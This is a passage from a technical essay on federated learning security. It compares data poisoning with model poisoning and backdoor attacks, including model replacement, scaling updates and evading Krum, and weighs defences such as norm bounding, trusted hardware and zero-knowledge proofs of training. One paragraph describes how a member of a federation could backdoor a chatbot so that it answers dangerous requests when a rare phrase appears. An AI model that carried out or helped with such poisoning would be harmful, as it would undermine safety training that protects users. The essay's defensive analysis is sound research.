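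$$\frac{1}{0.1\,T} \sum_{t > 0.9\,T} (a_t - \hat{a}_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. In the example of the model that collapses after round 400, this gives a loss of about 80 points. The choice of measure matters much less for data poisoning, which mostly slows or degrades training without a sudden collapse. Counting the best round therefore makes the gap between the attackers look smaller than it is.

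### A tenth of a client

The CIFAR-10 federation has 1,000 clients, so 0.01 percent of them is a tenth of a client. In the Purchase federation, 0.01 percent is half a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain how they simulated a fraction of a client.

The number of attackers may have been rounded up to one client. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, that client would be 0.1 percent of the federation, ten times the stated share. The server would select it about once every 40 rounds, so the model would have had about 40 rounds to reach the reported 82.9 percent accuracy before the first attack. That seems too fast for a model that ends up at 86.6 percent after all 1,000 rounds.

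Alternatively, each selected client may have had a 0.01 percent chance of being malicious. The first attack would then come at about round 400, which fits the reported accuracy better. For Purchase, the same method would select a malicious client 1.25 times per run on average, and 29 percent of runs would have no attack.

The data-poisoning result for CIFAR-10 has an odd set-up too. With 0.1 percent of clients compromised, the attacker is a single client with 50 images. Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding noisy copies until that client had 50,000 images, as many as all the clients hold together. Even so, the attack lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The FEMNIST attackers also had 1,000 times as much data as an average client, ten times the paper's own limit for a real phone.

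### The same share of clients

Comparing the attackers at different maximum shares of clients is valid only if those maximums are right, and little evidence supports them. Comparing the attackers at equal shares avoids this problem.

Suppose 1 percent of the FEMNIST clients are malicious and the server uses a plain average. A model poisoner is selected in about 40 percent of rounds, so it typically stops the training within the first three rounds. The model never becomes useful, and the damage is clear even when accuracy is measured at the best round.

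Data poisoning with the same number of clients destroys far less accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client between one and 10,000 times as much data as an average client, and accuracy losses rose only slightly as the amount of data grew. With up to 1,000 times as much data and up to 1 percent of clients compromised, they call the losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 negligible. But they also call the losses under a plain average "non-trivial and dataset dependent", so "negligible" may understate them. They also report negligible losses with 10 percent of clients compromised, as long as each compromised client has a realistic amount of data.

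A plot in Shejwalkar's dissertation shows how much accuracy dynamic label flipping destroys on FEMNIST with up to 10 percent of clients compromised. Its scale ends at about 16 points, which gives a rough idea of the worst case for this attack. A model poisoner with the same clients would destroy nearly all of the model's accuracy.

These results are for label flipping, a fairly crude form of data poisoning. Bouaziz and colleagues' optimised images sometimes destroyed a network when they made up 1 percent of the data, although their attacker could see the model and make new images at every step. A smarter data poisoner might therefore do more damage than Shejwalkar and colleagues found, but this would be hard for the blind attacker in their experiments.

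### Newer work on untargeted attacks

TFLlib, a test framework Chen and colleagues released in 2026, could in principle provide a second comparison. It includes both label flipping and attacks that manipulate the update directly, such as reversing its sign. It simulates 100 clients, 1 to 10 percent of them malicious, and trains on images, text and tables. The server selects ten clients per round and takes a plain average of their updates.

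However, the main text gives no accuracy losses for the individual untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues say they left out those plots because the plots were incomplete. The preprint is unfinished in other ways too. They announce nine untargeted attacks but list ten, and the question of why they chose these attacks still appears in the text as a note.

The framework also forbids attackers from scaling up their updates. Chen and colleagues argue that scaling visibly lowers the model's accuracy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid it. That reasoning makes sense for a backdoor attack, but less so for an untargeted attack, which aims to lower accuracy. If TFLlib's untargeted results do appear, they will show what a model poisoner can do without scaling, its most effective method against plain averaging.

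Comparing *XFED* with *PCDM* doesn't fill the gap either. *XFED*'s attackers write their own updates, while *PCDM*'s attacker poisons the data with images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). But the two papers also use different set-ups, so any difference in their accuracy losses would reflect those as well as the attackers' different powers.

### When the server limits the length of updates

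Norm bounding takes away the model poisoner's ability to overwhelm everyone else. In a round of 50 equally weighted clients, with updates limited to length $\tau$, one malicious client can move the global model by at most $\tau/50$. Over a full FEMNIST run of 500 rounds, the most that all the malicious updates together can directly move it is:

| Compromised fraction | Expected malicious selections | Maximum total movement |
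|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 | $0.05\,\tau$ |
| 0.1% | 25 | $0.5\,\tau$ |
| 1% | 250 | $5\,\tau$ |
| 10% | 2,500 | $50\,\tau$ |

At 0.1 percent, all the attacks in the run add up to at most half the length of one client's longest permitted update. Honest clients also have hundreds of rounds to correct the damage.

The same limit applies to the data poisoner, who can often reach it by supplying enough mislabeled data. When that happens, the model poisoner cannot send a longer update than the data poisoner, but it can still choose a more harmful direction.

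The experimental results match this arithmetic. With each attacker at its own maximum, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset, whether the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. With 1 percent of clients compromised by either method, the loss was still below one point in most settings.

These losses are too small to show how much stronger model poisoning is. An attack that lowers accuracy by 0.8 points is four times as strong as one that lowers it by 0.2, but few operators would care. The difference between the attackers was at most about one point in most settings, whereas under a plain average it was most of the model's accuracy.

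Longer training gives the model poisoner more rounds in which to attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 percent of clients compromised. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, but it fell by up to 5 points under norm bounding. This suggests that norm bounding may be somewhat weaker than the more elaborate rules over a long run, although the paper describes its protection as equivalent. Production training can last 10,000 rounds. The paper doesn't report a 5,000-round data-poisoning run, so it isn't clear whether the gap between the attackers also grows with time.

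Norm bounding takes much less computation, however. The server only has to measure the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients.

The amount of data honest clients held had no consistent effect on the attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests with norm bounding and 1 percent of clients compromised, projected gradient ascent and static label flipping became weaker as the honest clients' datasets grew from 10 images to 50, probably because more data made the honest updates better at correcting the damage. On FEMNIST, larger datasets made no difference under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. Under a plain average, model poisoning on CIFAR-10 did more damage as the datasets grew.

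When attackers controlled 10 percent of clients, the defences began to fail. Label flipping became effective against norm bounding, and on FEMNIST the attacks did more damage under trimmed mean than under norm bounding, even though trimmed mean is supposed to tolerate up to 25 percent. No realistic attacker controls 10 percent of a billion phones, but a single dishonest hospital in a federation of ten makes up 10 percent of the clients.

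### Federations of institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 institutions that all take part in every round. The attackers were the institutions' customers or patients, who supplied mislabeled data, and each attacker had 100 times as much data as an average user. With up to 10 percent of users malicious, the loss of accuracy was negligible even when the server took a plain average of the updates. It made no difference whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

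This is good evidence that label flipping by a small minority of customers won't ruin a federation of that size. The experiment also covers some dishonest institutions, since in the concentrated case a few institutions train mostly on poisoned data. Ten percent of 50 institutions is five. But a single bank in a federation of five controls 20 percent of the updates, a larger share than the experiment tested.

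The paper describes model poisoners as impractical in this setting and leaves them out of its experiment, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between the two attackers. Under a plain average, the gap would be even larger than in a phone federation, because a dishonest bank takes part in every round and can replace the global model whenever it likes.

Norm bounding would stop that, but one bank out of five could still contribute up to a fifth of the total movement in every round. Direction matters much more at that level, and a bank that writes its own update can choose it freely. It is an open question how much more damage such a bank could do than one that only poisons its records.

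## How well each attacker can plant a backdoor

Data poisoning is better suited to planting a backdoor than to ruining a model. Most of a backdoor attacker's dataset agrees with the other clients' data, because the attacker wants the model to get nearly everything right. An untargeted attacker wants wrong answers on ordinary inputs, so the honest clients' data work against it in every round.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify green cars as birds. The attacker fills its client's dataset with ordinary, correctly labelled photographs and adds some green cars labelled "bird". A neural network usually has enough capacity to learn both the ordinary task and the exception. Running the prescribed training code on this dataset trains the model to do both, because doing both lowers the loss, so the attacker has no reason yet to change the code.

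But averaging the clients' updates dilutes the exception, and honest training gradually overwrites it in later rounds, especially if honest clients also have green cars in their data. A data poisoner can only counter this by taking part in more rounds or using more clients.

### Model replacement

A model poisoner can avoid this with the scaling trick, which *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* calls *model replacement*. The server in its experiments divides the sum of the updates by the total number of clients, $n$, rather than by the number in the round, and multiplies the result by a rate $\eta$:

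$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \text{ in round}} \Delta_k$$

An attacker with a backdoored model $X$ therefore sends $\frac{n}{\eta}(X - \theta_t)$.

With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the multiplier is 100. Suppose one parameter is 2.00 in the global model and 2.50 in the attacker's. If the attacker sends the unscaled difference of 0.50, the server divides it by 100 and moves the parameter to only 2.005. If the attacker first multiplies it by 100 and sends 50, the parameter moves to 2.50. Nine honest clients who each send an update of 0.02 add only another 0.0018.

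These are the settings of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, where the server picks 10 of the 100 clients in each round. With $\eta = 1$, the server moves the model only a tenth as far as an ordinary average of the ten updates would, so the multiplier is 100 instead of 10. The paper's other experiment trains a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, with about 80,000 clients and $\eta = 800$. The multiplier is again 100, but 100 clients take part in each round, so the server takes an ordinary average.

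The attacker doesn't have to know $n$ or $\eta$. It can raise the multiplier each time the server selects it and check whether the backdoor works. A multiplier that is too small moves the model only part of the way to $X$, but the paper found that this can be enough to plant the backdoor.

### How many clients each attack needs

In the image experiment, the attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. In the text experiment, the attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

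When the server selected one model poisoner in one round, the backdoor's accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent and then gradually declined. Ordinary accuracy didn't suffer. Data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

The paper also let the attackers take part repeatedly over 100 rounds and measured the backdoor's average accuracy. These are the numbers of clients that each attacker needed for similar results, with the number of times the server would select one of them:

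| Task | Attack | Compromised clients | Expected selections in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 1 of 100 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning | 20 of 100 | 200 |
| Word prediction | Model replacement | 8 of 80,000 | 1 |
| Word prediction | Data poisoning | 400 or 2,000 of 80,000 | 50 or 250 |

The last row has two values because the paper's introduction gives 400 clients, or 0.5 percent, while its results section gives 2.5 percent. The data poisoner needed 20 times as many clients for images, and either 50 or 250 times as many for text.

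Dilution alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose honest training on the poisoned data would take a client from the current model to $X$, and honest clients never push the model back. Each unscaled update then closes about 1 percent of the remaining distance. Ten selections close 10 percent of it, 50 close 39 percent, and 200 close 87 percent, while model replacement closes all of it at once. This calculation is crude because a backdoor's accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the distance closed.

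The server in the image experiment changes the global model slowly, which probably makes the data poisoner look less effective. With an ordinary average of ten updates, each poisoned update would move the global model 10 percent of the way toward the poisoned model, and one client selected ten times would move it 65 percent of the way. Honest updates would also erase the backdoor faster, so it might not end up any stronger, but it would take hold sooner, which matters when the score is averaged over 100 rounds, including the early ones. Production training can run far longer, which gives a slow attack much more time.

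It is also unclear whether the data poisoner trained honestly, because the paper's description allows it to change its learning rate and number of epochs. These changes may not have helped it, however. In the settings listed for CIFAR-10, attackers train for six epochs instead of two, but their learning rate starts at half the honest one and falls tenfold every two epochs. Summed over the epochs, an attacker's learning rates come to a little over half of an honest client's.

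Data poisoning was least effective at planting a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, which the attacker can stamp on any image. Model replacement planted this backdoor, but with data poisoning the backdoor's accuracy stayed at 10 percent, the same as chance.

In the word-prediction test, model replacement needed 0.01 percent of clients, the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. Data poisoning needed 5 to 25 times the largest share they consider practical for that attack. If those limits are roughly right, only the model poisoner could plant this backdoor in a keyboard app that takes a plain average of client updates.

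### A thousand copies of one sandal

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* compares the attackers on the narrower task of making the model misclassify a single image. Ten clients each hold an equal share of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, and all ten take part in every round. One of them tries to make the model classify a particular image of a sandal as a sneaker.

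The model poisoner trained on that one sandal image and multiplied its update by ten. The global model misclassified the image with 93 percent confidence in the third round and 99 percent in the fourth, and still learned to classify other clothes well. The data poisoner added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled "sneaker", to its client's ordinary images. Neither identical copies nor slightly noisy ones affected the global model's answer.

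This was a hard test for a data poisoner because sandals are common in the training data. The nine honest clients held about 5,400 of them, all correctly labelled, and trained on them in every round.

Another result in the same paper suggests that a different dataset might have worked, at least against a server that combined updates differently. When the server took the median of each parameter instead of the average, the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with close to 90 percent confidence in 11 of 14 rounds, even though the malicious client didn't multiply its update. The client had trained only on the mislabelled image, so a data poisoner could presumably produce a similar update by deleting the rest of its dataset. The attack, which the paper presents as model poisoning, may therefore not require control of the code.

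### When the server limits the length

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested norm bounding on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's 7s as 1s. It knew the norm limit and, in the main test, controlled a client in every round.

Such an attacker has to find a backdoored model so close to the global one that the update still fits within the limit after being multiplied by about 30. With a limit of 3, the backdoored model can be at most 0.1 away. That limit defeated the attack and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 stopped the attack only when the server also added a little random noise.

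In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. If a data poisoner's update reaches that length, a model poisoner under a length limit of 3 can send one only 1.5 times as long. Without the limit, it could have multiplied its update by 30 or more. The experiment didn't include a data poisoner, so the 1.5 is calculated rather than measured, but it suggests that a tight limit removes nearly all of the gain from scaling. The model poisoner can still choose the direction of its update.

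*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a later replication on other datasets, found norm bounding less effective. The defence cut the backdoor's accuracy from 90 to 26 percent on CIFAR-10, but three backdoors on Reddit comments still reached about 60 to 70 percent, and backdoor accuracy on tweets was 43 percent.

Text models may be harder to protect because a backdoor can be stored in parameters that honest clients seldom change. In the word predictor from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, 94 percent of the parameters belonged to individual words, and a client changed only those for words in its own data. Few clients will therefore overwrite the backdoor if its trigger is rarely typed. This would help a data poisoner as much as a model poisoner.

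### Inputs that nobody else has

Data poisoning did much better when the attacker chose rare inputs. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many planes but none of Southwest's, so honest clients had no data that directly contradicted the false label. In a second test, the attacker tried to make the model classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

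They compared three attackers with increasing control:

- The first changes only the dataset and trains honestly.
- The second also changes the training code, so that the model never strays further than a chosen distance from the global one.
- The third does the same and then scales up its update, staying within the server's limit.

In the tests against defences, an attacker took part in one round out of ten, with ten clients per round, and so supplied 1 percent of all updates. The table shows which attacks got through. (RFA is a rule that takes a kind of median of whole updates.)

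| Server's defence | Data only | Restricted training | Restricted training and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | yes | yes | yes |
| RFA | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-Krum | tweets only | yes | yes |
| Krum | no | yes | not tested |

A data poisoner with 1 percent of the updates could get a backdoor past norm bounding. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker planted the backdoor bit by bit over many rounds.

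Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the data poisoner on images because training on unusual data produced long updates, far from everyone else's. On tweets, the poisoner's updates were close enough to the others for Multi-Krum to accept, but not for Krum. The attackers who controlled the code could keep their updates short. A data poisoner may be able to shorten its updates by using fewer examples, as Shejwalkar and colleagues' label flipper did against Multi-Krum, but this gives it much less precise control.

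The attack was also weak when special images made up too little of the attacker's data, or all of it. Wang and colleagues recommend that they make up more than half. The thousand sandals were only about 14 percent of their attacker's data, which may be another reason they had no effect.

To do any of this, the data poisoner needs to know which inputs are rare, which it can often guess, but it doesn't need to read the global model. The attack can work even when honest clients have some of these inputs. It grew weaker as they received more of the special images with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of those images.

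### Changing the answer for a whole class

A data poisoner loses this advantage when its target is common. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), malicious clients relabel all their dog images as cats and then train normally. This is strictly a targeted attack rather than a backdoor, because it affects every dog image, not just a few unusual ones.

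They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 clients, with five in each round, and trained for 200 rounds. The model's *recall* for dogs, the share of dogs it recognized, fell as follows:

| Malicious clients | Fall in recall for dogs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

At 40 percent, the model no longer recognized any dogs, but its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy might miss the failure.

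Anyone who can relabel photographs can carry out this attack without knowing anything about the model. But honest clients also have dog photographs, correctly labeled, so a small group of attackers has little effect. One attacker among 50 clients had no measurable effect. Tolpegin and colleagues also found that the model could recover if the poisoning stopped early, so attackers do best when they take part often in the later rounds.

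### Generated images, optimized triggers and chatbots

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacks image classifiers that inspect industrial products, such as sheets of steel. The attacker relabels one class as another in its client's own photographs and trains an image generator on the result. The generator produces images that look like, say, scratched steel but carry the label for a different defect.

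Liu and colleagues call this data poisoning, but their attacker also has access to the client's training procedure and model parameters, and the full attack can scale up the update. However, the default multiplier is 1 (no scaling), so the main results appear to show what honest training on the generated images can do. The generator learns only from the client's own photographs, so the unscaled attack doesn't need to read the global model.

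With 8 of 20 clients malicious, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 84 percent of examples in the targeted class, averaged over three datasets. The abstract gives 83.97 percent as the margin over earlier attacks, but according to the main text it is the success rate, and the margin is 16 to 31 points. Overall accuracy fell by about nine points, which is a lot for an attack meant to be hidden, although some loss is unavoidable when a model has only four to six classes and gets most of one wrong.

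One of the attacks it beat was the model-poisoning attack from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. A model poisoner could have used the same images, so the result shows that the older attack was far from the best that a model poisoner could do in this setting, not that data poisoning is the stronger method. Because 40 percent of the clients were malicious, the result is also a poor guide to attacks with few malicious clients.

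Attackers who mark images with a trigger can also test many patterns and keep one that the model learns quickly. This is easier if they can read the global model, but a substitute model may be good enough, since the poisoned images that Geiping and colleagues made using one network also worked on others.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that text backdoors needed much shorter updates when the trigger words were rare and the target words were common. Teaching the model to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "palatable" took an update of length 89.5 after scaling. Changing the target to "delicious" reduced the length to 53.3, and also changing "is" to "tastes" reduced it to 26.7. An attacker may not need a model to choose such words, because they can count how common words are in any large collection of text.

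Federated fine-tuning of a chatbot, in which several organisations train an existing language model further on their own examples, should be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A malicious member could add examples in which the chatbot answers dangerous requests, or does so only when the request contains an odd phrase. It could write these examples as plain text without reading the global model, and the prescribed code would train on them like any others. Honest members' examples of refusals would counteract training to answer dangerous requests in general, but probably not training to answer those containing a phrase that nobody else uses. The word-prediction experiment used a network with only 10 million parameters, so it is at best a loose guide to how many malicious members such an attack would need.

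### What control of the code still adds

If the trigger is rare and the server limits the length of updates, a data poisoner can plant some of the same backdoors as a model poisoner, but it usually needs more rounds. That may not matter to a dishonest hospital that takes part in every round, but it matters a great deal to the owner of one phone, who may be selected only once. If the server takes a plain average of the updates, a client selected once can plant a backdoor by model replacement but can achieve almost nothing with poisoned data.

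Success in one round may not last. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, backdoors planted very early in training soon faded, while those planted near the end tended to stay for a long time, but a phone can't choose when the server selects it. The paper counts an attack as successful if the backdoor works well in even one round. Chen and colleagues prefer an average over the last tenth of training, under which a backdoor that has faded counts less and data poisoners who keep returning count more.

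The two papers also disagree about whether scaling harms ordinary accuracy. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found no harm, but Chen and colleagues did. Coordination might explain part of the difference. If two clients in the same round each send a fully scaled update, the model overshoots $X$ by as much as it had fallen short. The attackers in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* avoid this by dividing one scaled update among themselves. Liu and colleagues also found that scaling damaged accuracy, but their malicious clients trained only on poisoned images, so scaling gave more weight to models whose training had left out the ordinary task.

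Controlling the code helps an attacker most when it knows the defence. It can add a term to its loss that penalizes whatever the server checks for, so that the trained model has the backdoor but looks normal. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* did this against Krum, a defence that keeps only one update. The attacker alternated between teaching the wrong label and keeping its update close to the previous round's honest average. In a federation of ten clients, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and in those rounds it discarded all the honest updates that would have diluted the backdoor.

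Even a model poisoner needed many more clients to overcome norm bounding combined with random noise. In the word-prediction test from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. The paper had to leave five of its ten trigger sentences out of one test because their backdoored models exceeded the norm bound. A tighter norm bound and more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

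## Making clients prove that they trained honestly

If a server could verify that every client ran the prescribed code, a model poisoner could do no more than a data poisoner. The server would accept only reachable updates, those that honest training can produce from some permitted dataset, and would have to check this without seeing the data. Methods range from checking the length of an update to checking the whole computation, but almost none of them verify the data itself.

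### Limits the client applies to itself

Ordinary norm bounding requires the server to measure each update, which it can't do under secure aggregation. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system for phones built at Google, in which each encrypted sum covers up to a few hundred phones. The server could limit the length of each sum, but the limit would have to leave room for all the honest updates, and a single attacker could use most of that room.

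The client's training program can do the limiting instead. This already happens in *local differential privacy*, a privacy method in which clients disguise their updates before sending them. In one common version, the client shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to at most $C$ and adds random noise to the total for the batch $b$:

$$g = \frac{1}{|b|} \left( \sum_{i \in b} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

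where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A data poisoner can't avoid either step. The clipping also puts a definite limit on the gradients of a deep network, which the server otherwise can't calculate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $C = 4$, ten steps can move the local model by at most 4, plus the noise, whatever images the attacker supplies. A model poisoner can simply delete both steps.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, measured how much an attacker gains by deleting them. Two of 20 clients reversed their gradients to increase the loss. In one version of the attack they still applied the clipping and noise, and in the other they skipped both. The global model's error rates under a plain average were:

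| Dataset and network | No attack | Attackers apply clipping and noise | Attackers skip them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 48.6% | 74.2% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, small network | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 22.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |

An error rate of 90 percent is equivalent to random guessing. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, skipping the clipping and noise made an already bad model no better than random guessing, but on Fashion-MNIST it made no difference. Skipping them could even weaken the attack. When the server used Multi-Krum and 15 percent of clients were malicious, attackers who kept the clipping and noise raised the Fashion-MNIST error to 30.6 percent, while those who skipped them barely changed it, presumably because Multi-Krum rejected their updates.

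In both versions of the attack, the attacker must control the code, since honest training never reverses a gradient. The experiment therefore shows how much clipping and noise weaken the attack, but not how much damage a real data poisoner would do under the same limits. The noise also makes the model less accurate for everyone else. Even without an attack, ResNet-18 misclassified 37 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13 percent in Shejwalkar and colleagues' noiseless simulation, though the two set-ups differ in other ways.

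### Proving only the length

The server can enforce a length limit on model poisoners too by demanding a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The client first sends a *commitment* to its update, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the update later. It then proves that the committed update has length at most $\tau$ and is the one it added to the encrypted sum.

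A length proof has to cover only the square of each entry in the update and the sum of those squares, which is far less work than proving a whole training run. It prevents a client from multiplying its update by 100 or $10^{20}$. But the client can still send any vector $v$ with $\lVert v \rVert \le \tau$, including many that no dataset could produce. A length proof therefore gives a federation with secure aggregation the same protection as ordinary norm bounding.

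### Checking that the phone is genuine

*Attestation* is evidence from a device's hardware or operating system that it is running genuine, unmodified software. Bonawitz and colleagues used Android's version because they wanted phones to take part anonymously, so the server couldn't ask users to log in. They write that it helps keep out fake devices and modified apps. *Project Florida* (2023), a federated learning service, requires each device to present a certificate describing its hardware, software and configuration before joining a task. It accepts verdicts from Google's Play Integrity and Huawei's SysIntegrity.

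This is probably the cheapest check for an app developer, because the phone's maker has already built it and the training itself doesn't change. It makes life harder for an attacker who has rooted 100,000 phones. It does nothing about 100,000 genuine phones on which people, or scripts, type the wrong words. Bonawitz and colleagues mention content farms on uncompromised phones as a possible concern but don't address them. (They describe attestation as some protection against "data poisoning", but the paper they cite for this is *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, whose main attack requires control of the code.)

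Attestation can also miss an attacker who takes over the software after the check. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) gives the example of memory bugs that let an attacker run code on a small connected device. If thousands of identical devices have the same bug, one exploit may work on all of them.

### Training inside protected hardware

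Many processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The hardware measures the program when it loads and signs the measurement, so the server can confirm that the right training code started. OpenFL, a framework from Intel, can run its clients this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as partly a defence against model poisoning.

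*A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) timed two image classifiers on one server and three clients with Intel's TDX hardware. The table compares these results with those for Intel's older SGX, which Casella and others tested in an earlier study, and for PPFL, a system for mobile devices. It also includes Sentinel, a lighter design from *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

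| What the hardware protects | Machine | Training time relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one layer at a time (PPFL) | Arm mobile hardware | about 3 times |
| The training program (SGX, encrypted links) | Server | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| A whole virtual machine (TDX, encrypted links) | Server | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Only a recorder that watches the training (Sentinel) | Raspberry Pi | 1.09 to 1.20 times |

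A hospital could easily train for up to twice as long, but a phone with a short deadline might not be able to train for three times as long. PPFL also affected how well the model learned. It trains layer by layer because the protected area has little memory. PPFL is designed for privacy and hides the model from the client during training, which would also stop a data poisoner from reading it.

TDX is faster than SGX partly because it protects less strictly. Everyone who administers the virtual machine is inside the protected area. TDX suits a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it doesn't trust, but it does less to stop the bank's own administrators from altering an update. To prevent that, the server would probably have to accept updates only from sealed virtual machines that nobody can log in to.

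Sentinel leaves the training outside the protected area and puts only a recorder inside it. The recorder logs which functions the program calls, checks that nobody changes the learning rate, batch size or dataset once training begins, and tracks the gradients and weights from step to step. It signs the log together with a fresh random number from the server, so the client can't reuse an old log. The server took less than 7 milliseconds to check a log.

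In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the success rate of every tested backdoor to zero. Zhang and colleagues say that it mitigates both model and data poisoning, but the tests don't support the claim about data poisoning. Their "data-only" attacks replace the honest update in the device's memory with a malicious one, which is model poisoning. In computer security, "data-only" means that an attack corrupts a program's variables without redirecting its code. If the attacker mislabels the photographs before the program loads them, the recorder will log a normal training run. Sentinel also trusts the privileged code that controls memory, which may not be justified on a rooted phone.

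All of these designs rely on hardware in the possession of the client being checked. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExclaveFL* that protected hardware has repeatedly leaked secrets. An attacker who extracts the key for a client's attested connection can send any update and still appear genuine. Their system keeps the signing keys out of reach of all software and issues a signed record for each step, which links fingerprints of the input data, the code and the output. The full design needs changes to the processor's firmware, so they measured a version with slightly weaker security, which reduced training speed by less than 12 percent.

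Few platforms seem to offer any of this. Of the fourteen that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only Huawei's MindSpore lists trusted execution environments, and it lists them as a privacy feature.

### Taking the training away from the client

Google has a more drastic solution for its Gboard keyboard, which is to move training off the phone, although its stated reasons are privacy and efficiency. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, the phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Protected hardware on Google's side then trains the model, and it can decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log. The phone checks that log before it uploads anything.

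The phone no longer computes an update, so a model poisoner has nothing to rewrite. The phone also receives no global models during training and can't change its data between rounds. Even an attacker with full control of the phone can therefore only poison the data once, without seeing the model, which is the weakest position for an attacker. Clipping, noise and limits on dataset size would apply to every client, because the server runs the program. The attacker also doesn't have physical possession of the protected hardware.

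The system also makes it harder for an attacker to take part more often than other people. Under the old system, phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so an attacker could presumably have gained by leaving phones plugged in all day. For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads and trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Those rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so the system used each upload about 1.1 times on average.

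A rooted phone can still upload text that nobody typed, which makes it easy to poison data on a large scale. The public log and the hardware provide assurance that the server will behave correctly, but not that the phone's data are real. The approach also requires encrypted data to leave the device, which some hospitals may not accept. Google had used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

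### Proving the training itself

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* could in principle verify honest training without special hardware. The client commits to its dataset, trains on it, and proves that the prescribed algorithm produces the result from the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which does this for a type of decision-tree model, defines a sound proof as one that nobody can produce without knowing such a dataset. In federated learning, such a proof would show that a client's update is reachable, meaning that the prescribed algorithm can produce it from some dataset.

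The proof also has to cover the random order of the batches. If the client could pick the order, it could try thousands and prove that it trained with the most harmful one, so the server should supply the random seed.

These proofs are still very slow to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long, often random, and carries its state from each step to the next. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that VeriLoRA can prove the fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, a client that takes ten steps per round would need 20 to 42 minutes, plus a few minutes to make the commitment, which a bank could manage but a phone could not.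 A client that takes a thousand steps would need 34 to 69 hours, which is too long even for a bank.

Smaller models need less work, but the work grows with the amount of data. *Trusted Compute Units* (2025) tested federated local training both in a cloud provider's protected hardware and with a general-purpose proof system. The overhead of the proofs rose faster once a client had more than 320 examples, a number well within the range Shejwalkar and colleagues consider normal for a phone.

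One of the statements *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove is that a committed language model achieves a claimed score on public text. That proof alone wouldn't stop a model poisoner, who could write a backdoored model directly and truthfully report its good score.

### Fixing the data in advance

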